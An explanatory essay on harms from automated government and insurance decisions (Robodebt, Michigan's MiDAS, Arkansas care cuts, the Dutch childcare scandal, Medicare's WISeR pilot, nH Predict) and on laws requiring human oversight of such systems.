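Robodebt raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’*, or roughly $4,000 each. The government collected more than $750 million of this from 381,000 people, The New Daily (2023) reported. It later refunded the money, cancelled the unpaid debts and agreed to pay $112 million in compensation. Lawyers reopened that settlement after the royal commission uncovered more evidence. In June 2026 a judge approved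 a second settlement, which gives about 125,000 people a total of $475 million, or $3,800 each on average. The scheme was meant to save money, but SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts its total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion.

Some losses cannot be repaired. People went without food, and mothers told the royal commission about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Compensation could also have counted as income and reduced the victims' current benefits. In September 2026 the government was preparing a law to prevent this, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

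### Michigan: fraud findings without a person

Robodebt's letters alleged an overpayment, but Michigan's unemployment agency used software to find people guilty of fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency's new system, MiDAS, compared claims with employers' records and issued fraud findings automatically. Like Robodebt, it spread earnings evenly over a period, so someone who had worked for only part of a quarter appeared to have hidden wages. The agency added large penalties and seized paychecks and tax refunds to recover the money.

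When the state reviewed the fraud findings that no employee had checked, 93 percent were wrong, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. An accusation from the MiDAS software alone was therefore almost worthless as evidence, although the software didn't get 93 percent of all claims wrong, because most claims never led to a finding of fraud. Robert Charette reported in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* (2018) that 44 percent of the findings that involved staff were also wrong. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that even poor human checking stopped many false accusations. The 44 percent error rate also suggests that adding a reviewer would not have made the process acceptable.

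Michigan wrongly accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million, on top of earlier refunds, but only to people from whom it had first taken money on or after March 9, 2015. Four claimants also sued the contractors that had worked on the system, which had cost the state about $47 million to build. InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K* reports that they settled for an average of $45,000 each, far more than a typical member of the larger group could expect.

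### Arkansas: a cut nobody could explain

The formula that Arkansas adopted in 2016 for home care was much harder to follow than Robodebt's arithmetic, which anyone could have checked by hand. Until then, a nurse visited each disabled person in the programme and decided how many hours of help to allow. Under the new system, the nurse filled in a questionnaire, and software used the answers to put the person into a category with a fixed number of hours.

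The state had a good reason for the change, because two nurses could give the same person different hours. But Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. Her nurse could not tell her why. Colin Lecher reported in *The Verge* in 2018 that the software did not account properly for diabetes, and that it had mishandled cerebral palsy in a way that affected hundreds of people, mostly by reducing their hours. These mistakes were found only after a legal aid lawyer, Kevin De Liban, sued and had experts go through the calculations.

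In 2018 a state judge ordered Arkansas to stop using the formula because officials had not properly notified the public before adopting it. The ruling did not address whether the formula measured need correctly. In a separate case, a federal judge found that the state's letters had not adequately explained the cuts. A patient can't effectively contest a number without knowing which answer on a questionnaire produced it. The lack of proper notice and the inadequate letters would have been problems even if the software had contained no errors.

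### The Netherlands: a risk score and a harsh rule

The childcare benefits scandal that brought down the Dutch government in 2021 involved far more decisions by people. From 2013 the tax authority used a model to score applications by their risk of being wrong, and staff checked the riskiest. *Xenophobic Machines*, a 2021 report by Amnesty International, found that not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. Staff did not learn why the model had flagged a case.

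Most of the financial damage came afterwards, when officials reclaimed a whole year's benefit over small errors. In a hypothetical case, a parent who received €10,000 but could not prove payment of a €300 contribution would have to return all €10,000. The highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing approach until 2019. Officials also labelled many parents deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, which could disqualify them from an affordable repayment plan. Tens of thousands of parents were affected, and the state has since offered at least €30,000 to each one it recognises as a victim.

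The model selected people for scrutiny, and the rule determined how much an error cost them. A proportionate rule would have kept the bills small, even if biased scores still led to unfair checks. With fair scores, nationality would have mattered less, but the rule would still have ruined people. Human fraud teams also investigated whole childcare agencies and their customers without relying on the model. Amsterdam later tested its own welfare model for disparities between groups, but testing only the Dutch tax authority's scores would not have revealed how much a €300 mistake could cost.

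### How much of the harm came from automation

Bad laws and bad officials caused at least part of the harm in these cases. Dutch officials applied a cruel rule by hand, with the courts' approval. Australian officials misled other officials and the ombudsman. BTW Media points out that Robodebt used rules and data matching rather than artificial intelligence, and that later versions used more staff. These cases are not evidence about how accurately modern models predict.

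Robodebt's history does, however, help separate the effect of the averaging rule from the effect of automating it. Officers had used averaging for decades without mass harm, because they used it rarely and only as a last resort. At their old pace, they could have investigated about 90,000 cases over the four and a half years of the scheme. Even if they had misused averaging in every one, they would have raised less than a quarter as many debts as Robodebt did. Speed also made delay more harmful, because at 20,000 letters a week, each month officials spent defending the scheme could bring more than 80,000 further letters.

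Automation also removed the people most likely to notice errors. An officer who phones an employer and hears that someone left in December can see that averaging has produced an error. Under the automated process, nobody made that call unless the recipient did. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the royal commission as calling the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm". Officials were responsible for removing it, but they did so because software made the officer's work look dispensable.

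The software also gave officials an excuse, as theories of displaced blame describe. The National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted that at least two of the officials who designed Robodebt sincerely believed it applied the same last resort as before, since the calculation hadn't changed. This was easy to believe because the calculation didn't show that the search that used to come before it had been skipped. De Liban has recalled that nurses in Arkansas told patients the computer had made the decision.

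More capable software would not have solved Robodebt's basic problem. A person who earns $600 every fortnight and one who earns $1,200 a fortnight for half the year have the same yearly total, and no model can tell them apart from that total alone. A better model might guess correctly more often, but a guess is a poor basis for demanding money. But modern software could cheaply do the work that Robodebt dropped, such as writing to employers and reading the payslips they send back. In 2014 officials already expected a new payroll system that would report earnings each time an employer paid someone. With those figures, an automated calculation could have been fast and correct.

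Whether agencies would use it that way depends partly on whether anyone can still overrule the result. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) describes newer Australian government systems in which a reviewer who disagrees with a decision can only order another assessment, and the software then decides again. If the rule is at fault, not the assessment, the second decision will repeat the mistake.

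## Who is paid and who bears the errors

An agency that demands repayment of a debt that isn't owed, or an insurer that wrongly refuses to pay for treatment, usually keeps the money unless the affected person objects. Most people never object, so an operator can make many such mistakes and bear the financial cost of only a few.

### What a wrongful refusal costs the operator

Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses a treatment that would have cost it *D*. Let *a* be the chance that the patient appeals and *s* the chance that the appeal succeeds. On average, the insurer ends up paying

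a × s × D

If a treatment costs $1,000, 1 percent of patients appeal and 80 percent of appeals succeed, a wrongful refusal costs the insurer $8 on average. A patient who wins gets only what the insurer should have paid in the first place, so apart from the expense of handling the appeal, the insurer is never worse off than if it had approved the treatment.

KFF, a health policy research organisation, has analysed US federal data on appeals in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, and in the plans sold to individuals through HealthCare.gov. The table applies the formula to KFF's figures for 2023.

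| | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeed | Average cost of wrongly refusing $1,000 | Penalty needed to remove the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 1% | 80% | $8 | 125 times *D* |
| Medicare Advantage | 11.7% | 81.7% | $96 | About 10 times *D* |
| HealthCare.gov plans | Under 1% | 44% | Under $4.40 | More than 227 times *D* |

The last column is 1/(*a* × *s*). A Medicare Advantage insurer would gain from wrongful refusals unless each successful appeal cost it about ten times the price of the treatment. The rates *a* and *s* cover all refusals, including correct ones. Wrongly refused patients may appeal and win more often, so a wrongful refusal probably costs insurers somewhat more than one would calculate from the table.

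The formula also leaves out fines, lawsuits and customers who leave. Raza, Gerke and colleagues (2026), in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence*, link reports of blanket refusals to class actions, congressional investigations, and important hospitals and doctors leaving insurers' networks. A patient who goes without treatment may also get sicker and cost the same insurer more later.

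An insurer can make its software stricter without intending to. Its accounts show the full cost of a wrongful approval, but they show a wrongful refusal only if someone appeals. A manager who adjusts the software to reduce the errors that appear in the accounts will therefore make it refuse more claims, and may believe it has become more accurate.

### How Medicare's pilot pays for refusals

In WISeR, Medicare's advance-approval pilot, the company that reviews a request has a direct stake in the decision. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, assigned each of the pilot's six states to one company, which supplies the software and employs the reviewers. CMS formally runs the pilot, but Medicare's regular contractors pay or refuse claims according to the company's decision. Hanson reports that in May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits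 the government for Congress, concluded that the notice launching the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over these claims to the companies.

The regular contractors also review some claims before payment, and CMS pays them based on what the reviews cost. GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2026) contrasts this with the pilot, in which companies receive a share of the spending they prevent. The formula in CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) applies each time a company refuses a request for advance approval and the refusal stands.

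payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The regional benchmark is the average amount Medicare has recently spent when a patient in that area had the treatment, excluding the patient's share of the bill. The discount removes savings that Medicare was already making. It equals the proportion of claims for the treatment that the regular contractors refused as medically unnecessary in 2025. The quality multiplier is 100, 95 or 90 percent, depending on the company's scores on measures such as accuracy and speed.

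Critics of the pilot have usually put the companies' share of savings below 25 percent. *Unaccountable Care*, from CCAGW, a campaign group that wants to abolish the office running the pilot, puts it at 10 to 20 percent. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, put it at up to 20 percent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*. CMS changed the payment method in December 2025, so these figures may reflect earlier terms. Under the current rule, a company's share falls to 20 percent only if the discount and the quality penalty together cut its payment by a fifth.

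Implanted nerve stimulators, which treat pain, are among the more expensive treatments in the pilot. Medicare paid an average of $17,200 per stimulator service in 2024, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026). The table uses that national average as the benchmark, with an assumed discount of 5 percent.

| What the company decides | Company receives | Medicare saves after paying the company |
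|---|---|---|
| Approves the stimulator | $0 | $0 |
| Refuses it, with a top quality score | $4,085 | $13,115 |
| Refuses it, with the lowest quality score | $3,677 | $13,523 |
| Refuses it, then loses on appeal | $0 | $0 |

The company pays for its own reviews in every row, so it loses a little on each approval. A company that approved every request would have no income from the pilot.

### How far the safeguards go

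CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several protections against wrongful refusals besides the clinician's review of each one. A company receives only one payment per patient and treatment, however many times the doctor resubmits the request, and it must review each resubmission at its own expense. It gets nothing if it approves a resubmitted request, and it must repay the money if an appeal later succeeds. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payments or remove a company from the pilot. Doctors can earn an exemption from review if they submit at least ten requests and have 90 percent approved.

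Making companies pay for repeat reviews works best for cheap treatments. Refusing a treatment with a $300 benchmark earns the company about $71 under the same assumptions, so two further reviews at $50 each would turn that into a loss. For a $17,200 stimulator, it would take more than 80 such reviews.

Repayment depends on appeals, as in the operator's formula, and appeals are hard to bring. A doctor can resubmit a refused request any number of times, but to use Medicare's formal appeals process she must first provide the treatment, bill for it and have the claim refused. For a stimulator, the clinic or the patient must risk having to pay many thousands of dollars in order to appeal.

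If a doctor resubmits a request more than 120 days after the first refusal, CMS treats it as new, so the company keeps its payment for the earlier refusal even if the new request is approved. The company also keeps the payment if the patient gives up.

A company may refuse a request because of technical errors or gaps in the paperwork, and unless someone corrects them in time, that refusal can earn it as much as stopping a useless operation would. This could matter a great deal, because Virtix Health's *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* gives incomplete support in the documents as the most common reason for refusal. Virtix, which reviews requests in Washington state, also stresses that under the pilot's rules AI can approve requests but never refuse them. Refusals are left to clinicians, which is a protection if they look beyond the software's output, but they work for a company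 that earns money only from refusals.

The quality penalty is small. If a company refused 12 percent more requests and fell from the highest quality band to the lowest as a result, it would still earn 0.8 percent more (1.12 × 0.9 = 1.008). Removal from the pilot would be a much stronger deterrent, but CMS would first have to detect the bad decisions and be willing to act.

### The first months of the pilot

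EFF sued CMS for records of the pilot and published about 1,000 pages of them in September 2026. EFF (2026) reports that one request for approval had gone unanswered for 83 days, although companies are supposed to respond within three days. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved.

CMS had already sent the companies warnings, which became public in October. Hanson reports that the New Jersey company, Genzeon, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter in early February. Later that month, CMS learned that Arizona's company, Zyter, had sent no decision letters. In March, CMS told Virtix that the company's "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the rules. In an April survey, 16 hospitals in Washington reported that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks were taking four to eight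 weeks just to be approved.

The companies mostly blamed the rushed start, and Zyter said its problems had not affected its clinical reviews. Virtix says it cut its average response time from almost nine days to about half a day by the eleventh week. CMS nevertheless ordered Virtix to submit a plan for correcting missed deadlines, according to the law firm Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). Both accounts may be accurate, since an average of half a day can include some patients who waited weeks.

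The number of refusals doesn't show how many were wrong, because CMS chose treatments that it believed doctors were overusing. In early figures from Texas, about 62 percent of requests received approval at first, and 84 percent after further review by physicians, according to Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). Out of every 100 requests, physicians therefore approved 22 of the 38 that had failed initially, so they were not simply signing refusals, whatever their employer's incentives. Medicare Advantage plans often approve more than 90 percent of requests, but for a different mix of treatments.

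The best evidence on the pilot's effect is a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026. They used electronic health records to compare the six pilot states with the rest of the country. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) gives the main figures for the first six months.

| Treatment | Change in pilot states | Change in other states |
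|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −7% | +14% |
| Other treatments in the pilot | −22% | −4% |
| Treatments planned for the pilot but not yet included | −2% | +5% |

The two groups of states did not differ significantly on the treatments in the last row, which suggests that the approval requirement caused the differences in the other rows. The records also included patients who were not on Medicare and did not need approval, so the fall among Medicare patients was probably larger than the records show.

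The effect weakened between the first quarter and the second. Patients may have received treatment they had postponed, doctors may have learned what the companies wanted to see, or the companies may have cleared their backlogs. If the treatment was only postponed, Medicare saved much less than it appeared to in the first quarter. Neprash and Barnett could not tell whether patients would have benefited from the procedures they went without.

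Avoiding a procedure doesn't always save money. Dorota Gribbin, a doctor in New Jersey, told KFF Health News that one patient had already gone to the hospital for more expensive care by the time a back procedure was approved. More refusals also mean more appeals, which the government pays its regular contractors to handle.

The pilot was still running in early December 2026. In July the Senate voted 46 to 50, along party lines, against taking up a resolution to repeal it (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). A Republican-controlled House committee also approved a spending bill that would cut off its funding, but the bill stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps the pilot going expires on December 11. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, and a group of House Democrats has recommended ending the programme.

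### Software, pay or haste

CMS introduced the approval requirement, the software and the new way of paying reviewers at the same time, so comparing states can't separate the effects of the three changes. The delays seem to result mainly from haste. CMS launched the pilot about six months after announcing it. A month before the launch, Ohio's company, Innovaccer, told CMS that its software was unfinished and not fully tested, and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. EFF rightly presents this as a sign of a chaotic launch, but the immediate result would have been fewer refusals and no income for Innovaccer.

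The fall in treatment is probably due largely to the approval requirement itself. Health economists expected the requirement to reduce treatment whatever method the reviewers used, because earlier approval requirements had done so (*Medicare is Experimenting With Having AI Review Claims*, The Conversation, 2026). Some doctors may also stop proposing a treatment if it involves more paperwork, and the companies earn nothing from requests that are never made.

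AI could lead insurers to refuse more requests or fewer. It could approve the easy cases faster, but an insurer could then use the time saved to examine the remaining cases more strictly. The economists cite limited evidence that insurers refuse more requests when they use AI.

The pay rule gives companies a motive to refuse requests, but it can't alone explain why their refusal rates differ so widely, because all six work under the same rule. Virtix refused more than half of its requests, while the Texas company refused about 16 percent after physicians' review. The mix of requests may differ between the states.

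CMS could find out more by paying some companies a flat fee per review and letting others keep a share of the savings. Independent doctors could then decide a random sample of each company's cases again, including approvals. However, a flat fee gives a company no financial reason to look hard for waste.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Frances Walter's insurer had a stronger financial interest in refusing care than the WISeR companies do. Medicare pays a Medicare Advantage insurer a fixed monthly amount for each member, so when the insurer refuses care, it keeps all the money that care would have cost, rather than a quarter of it. The Conversation points out that WISeR at least makes the company's share fixed and visible. Its economists add that the companies' payments can't exceed the savings, though this holds only if patients refused treatment don't later need other care that costs as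 much.

UnitedHealth Group bought naviHealth, the maker of nH Predict, in 2020. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used the software to override doctors' judgements about nursing-home care. According to their complaint, patients who appealed got the refusal reversed more than 90 percent of the time, but only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appealed. At those rates, the insurer would end up paying, on average, about $1.80 of every $1,000 of care it wrongly refused.

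The complaint wrongly treats the 90 percent as the software's error rate. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so refusals that nobody contested may have been right more often. This is another form of the selective labels problem, and only an independent review of uncontested refusals could solve it.

Two other findings are grounds for suspicion, but they don't show how many refusals were wrong. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022, while the company was automating more of its reviews. Ross and Herman also reported that managers had told naviHealth staff to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the length the software predicted. A target that tight would leave staff little room to allow for a slow recovery, even if the predictions were accurate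 on average.

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the claims because Medicare law overrode them, but allowed the families to argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contract. The policy documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The surviving claims depend on whether the insurer kept that promise, so the families could win even if the software's forecasts were good.

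### Who else gains

The strongest reply to the distribution claim is that many people benefit when an insurer refuses useless treatment. In the stimulator example, Medicare keeps more than three-quarters of the money. Most of that goes to taxpayers and some to Medicare members, because the government sets their standard premium for outpatient care to cover about a quarter of its cost. Private insurers' savings are limited too, since Medicare Advantage plans must spend at least 85 percent of their revenue on care and quality improvements or return the difference to the government.

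Patients can also gain from a refusal. Bruce Moseley and colleagues (2002) randomly assigned 180 people with knee arthritis to keyhole surgery or a sham operation, in which the surgeon only made cuts in the skin. The real surgery did no more for pain or movement than the sham. WISeR covers this kind of surgery, and a patient who doesn't get it avoids the risks of an operation that is unlikely to help.

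The doctor who recommends a treatment can have a financial interest too. Traditional Medicare pays for each service, which can encourage doctors to order care that patients don't need. Yaver (2026) strongly opposes the WISeR pilot but sets out this argument for it in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*. Paying a reviewer for refusals creates an opposing financial interest. That could improve decisions if both sides had to prove their case to someone neutral, but in WISeR the company that profits from refusals also makes the decision.

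Medicare can sometimes cut waste without judging individual patients, which avoids the risk of a reviewer misreading a patient's file. KFF found that skin substitutes, which cover severe wounds, accounted for 83 percent of spending on WISeR treatments in 2024. Their average price per service had risen from $2,300 to $21,200 in five years. In January 2026 CMS fixed the price nationwide at about $127 per square centimetre for most uses, compared with an average of $1,470 in 2024. It expects this to reduce spending on skin substitutes by almost 90 percent.

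Where individual decisions are necessary, the gains are small and spread across many people, while the errors fall on a few. Suppose reviewers refuse 1,000 stimulators, correctly sparing 800 people an implant they didn't need and wrongly leaving 200 in pain. At the amounts above, the companies earn about $4.1 million and Medicare keeps about $13.1 million, or 40 cents for each of the 33 million people in traditional Medicare.

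A government could reasonably accept that trade, especially if doctors working without the software would have made as many mistakes. The savings would be large enough to compensate the 200, but WISeR has no provision for doing so. A patient who wins an appeal gets the treatment paid for but no compensation for the months of waiting.

### AI companies on handing over decisions

Companies that make AI have a broader argument for taking people out of decisions. If software makes fewer fatal mistakes than people do, insisting on a human decision means more people die. Waymo's crash record is the best current evidence for this argument, but it covers only driving.

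In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies disagreed in public about how much decision-making to hand over to AI. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. The article also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, argued for keeping humans in charge, though neither named Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

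Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, according to *Newsweek*'s *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction works for the extremes, but many of the decisions that organisations now automate lie between them. Deciding whether Medicare will pay for an operation is a limited task, like driving a car to an address, but it also exercises public power over someone who can't take the request to a different reviewer. Democratic control is also weak, even though clinicians sign the refusals. CMS did not submit the WISeR notice to Congress before it took effect, and GAO found that it should have.

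### What a financial interest shows

Everyone in that dispute works for a company that makes AI, and the companies compete with one another. Anthropic and OpenAI could gain customers if the public believed AI should make more decisions, and any of the three could gain from appearing more trustworthy than its rivals. People with a financial interest in a claim are likely to make it whether or not it is true, so their statements provide little evidence either way, and it would be a mistake to dismiss a claim because of that interest.

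Suppose a system has a 50 percent chance of being safe. An independent expert would call it safe 90 percent of the time if it were safe and 10 percent of the time if it were not, so the expert's approval raises the probability that it is safe to 90 percent. The company selling the system would call it safe 99 percent of the time if it were safe and 90 percent of the time if it were not, so the company's approval raises the probability only to 52 percent. The company's approval is almost useless as evidence, but it doesn't make the system less likely to be safe.

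Data that outsiders can check are useful even to readers who don't trust the speaker. Outsiders can partly check Waymo's crash figures. Virtix's average response time is harder to use because it doesn't show how long the slowest cases took. Knowing what a speaker stands to gain helps readers decide what to check, such as which cases the company counted and what it compared them with.

The same standard applies to critics. Doctors who complain about WISeR lose income when a reviewer refuses a procedure, and the lawyers suing UnitedHealth may earn a share of any award, but their evidence still deserves an answer. Having an interest also doesn't reliably predict which way someone will err. The campaign group that condemned WISeR's payments for encouraging refusals had reason to exaggerate them, yet the share it reported was lower than the 25 percent in CMS's own guide.

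Innovaccer told CMS, the agency that had hired it, that its software was not ready, but CMS launched the pilot on schedule anyway. The warning deserves more weight because a company would seldom risk its standing with a client by saying this unless it were true.

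## How law assigns responsibility for automated decisions

A company in the WISeR pilot that wrongly refuses a treatment usually loses at most its fee, so it has little financial reason to look for its own mistakes. Lawmakers and courts have tried to give the makers and operators of decision software more reason to do so. Some laws give people rights against automated decisions, some require a person to oversee the software, and some make a company pay for the harm the software causes.

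### Rights against automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, bans decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have legal effects or affect someone in a similarly significant way. The usual example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. An operator may still automate a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can put their own case, contest the outcome and ask for a human to intervene.

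A company might try to avoid the ban by selling only a prediction and leaving the decision to its customer. The German company SCHUFA sells credit scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ, who then asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that the lender had made the decision. The Court of Justice of the EU, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), held that producing the score could be an automated decision, because a poor score led the lender to refuse in almost all cases. The court reasoned that otherwise SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the lender generally could not explain it.

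The ruling applies when an operator "draws strongly" on a score. An applicant has to show this without seeing how the operator makes its decisions, and a lender could weaken her case by approving a few people with poor scores.

A second case settled what the maker must explain. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that Dun & Bradstreet must describe how it actually used her data, clearly enough for her to understand and challenge the result, and that handing over the algorithm is not enough, according to the court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). It could tell her, for example, that she would have passed if she had lived at her address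 for two years instead of one. If Dun & Bradstreet thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

A regulator can fine a company that breaks these rules up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, but the fine goes to the state. An affected person who wants compensation must prove a breach, a loss and a link between the two.

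### How a nominal reviewer removes the rights

The UK kept a copy of Article 22 after leaving the EU and replaced it on February 5, 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, operators can automate most significant decisions that don't use sensitive data such as health records, but Article 22C requires them to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards" in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The Public Law Project's *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* objected that the bill would take away people's right to meaningful human involvement in most decisions.

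These safeguards apply only if a decision has "no meaningful human involvement". If a hypothetical lender refuses 100,000 applications a year, this condition affects how many of those refusals the safeguards cover.

| How the lender decides | Yearly cost | Applicant's rights under Article 22C |
|---|---|---|
| Software refuses, and 5 percent of applicants ask for a human review costing £40 | £200,000 | All four |
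| A clerk paid £20 an hour signs each refusal in ten seconds | About £5,600 | None, unless someone shows that the review was empty |
| A reviewer paid £20 an hour spends 15 minutes on each refusal | £500,000 | None |

The cheapest arrangement is the one in which nobody judges the case and the applicant appears to have no right to contest it.

That arrangement is unlawful if the lender treats the clerk's signature as meaningful involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is the UK's data protection regulator. Under its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should in every case consider the relevant data before the decision takes effect, understand the system's limits and have the authority to change the outcome. Spot checks don't count, and the operator should keep a record of what the reviewer did. The clerk would fail this test, but the lender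 holds the timings that would prove it. In a separate assessment, the ICO (2026) noted evidence that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently.

Lawyers already present employers with a choice. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that an employer can accept that its process is automated and provide the safeguards, or redesign the process so that people are meaningfully involved. Both options are legitimate, but an applicant can't easily tell whether someone is meaningfully involved or a clerk is spending ten seconds on each case.

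In *The Data Use and Access Bill*, a briefing for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, Mariano delli Santi (2025) proposed extending people's rights over fully automated decisions to partly automated ones. A lender could then no longer avoid its duties by adding a clerk to the process. It is hard to decide how far to extend the rights, because few decisions now involve no software at all. An official who looks up a figure in a database should probably not trigger the same duties as one who signs a machine's recommendation.

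Older British law may already fill some of the gap. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, the House of Lords ruled against a minister who had overridden a local council without properly finding out whether its school plan could work. Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation must also inquire whether the system is suitable and reliable. This duty applies even when a person makes the decision. But it binds only public authorities, and a court will step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. A claimant who wins normally gets a fresh decision rather than compensation.

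The EU has considered loosening its own rule, Article 22. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, the European Commission proposed that the article should no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that an early draft by the member states dropped the idea. The Council of the EU announced the member states' agreed position on October 21 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026), and negotiations with the European Parliament come next (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Article 22 applies as it stands until those negotiations finish.

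### Duties to oversee the software

The EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person signs. It treats software as high-risk if an operator uses it for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring or public benefits. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. Under Article 26, operators must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell affected people about its use. Article 86 lets an affected person ask the operator to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a person took part in making it.

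These duties were originally due to take effect on August 2, 2026, according to Steptoe's *The European Commission published its proposed reform of the EU data protection*. In May 2026 the Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to postpone them to fixed dates, and the Parliament voted in June, as Digital Policy Alert records. The new dates are December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and benefits, and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement does not mention Article 86, but that article relies on the same definition of high-risk software, so it will probably have little effect before the new dates.

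An operator that violates Article 26 of the EU AI Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, but the Act gives people affected by a decision no right to compensation. A maker can argue that its system is not high-risk because it does only preparatory work, though this defence is unavailable if the system profiles people.

Several American states have a narrower rule for health insurance. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed doctor or other qualified clinician to refuse care on medical grounds. Arizona passed a law in 2025 that requires a medical director to review each such refusal individually and exercise independent judgement. State regulators can penalise insurers that disobey, but a patient still has to appeal to get the treatment. These laws also don't cover every plan, because federal law governs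 Medicare Advantage plans like Frances Walter's and exempts many plans that employers fund themselves from state rules.

The weakness of requiring only a doctor's signature was apparent before these laws passed. Many states already required doctors to review refusals made on medical grounds when ProPublica investigated the insurer Cigna in 2023. Its reporters found that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months by signing off batches that software had flagged, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. Cigna disputed the account. Arizona's requirement of individual review would make batch signing unlawful, but to enforce it, someone would still have to check how long doctors spent on each claim.

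### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who ran the bail and loan experiments with Chen, thinks such rules can do harm even when operators obey them. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022), he examined 41 policy documents. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" involvement without defining it precisely. He argues that people can't reliably provide the protection these policies assume, and that the promise of protection makes it easier for agencies to adopt software they should not use at all.

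In one of Green's examples, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges could consult COMPAS at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, so there is no reason to use one that may not change any.

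He also argues that oversight lets makers and agencies "have it both ways". Austria's employment service praised the objectivity of software that helps decide what support jobseekers get, but called it only a second opinion when people criticised it. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, all three companies behind the system blamed the officers. The police chief also blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The officers did investigate badly, but the chief and the companies were responsible for giving them such an unreliable tool.

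Green would make the agency justify the software before using it. The agency would have to show that using the software doesn't violate basic rights, that the decision doesn't depend too heavily on individual discretion, and that the software is accurate and open to inspection. If the agency planned to rely on reviewers, it would also have to test whether they improved decisions, first in an experiment with members of the public and then with the staff who would do the work. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires similar approval from its city council for surveillance technology.

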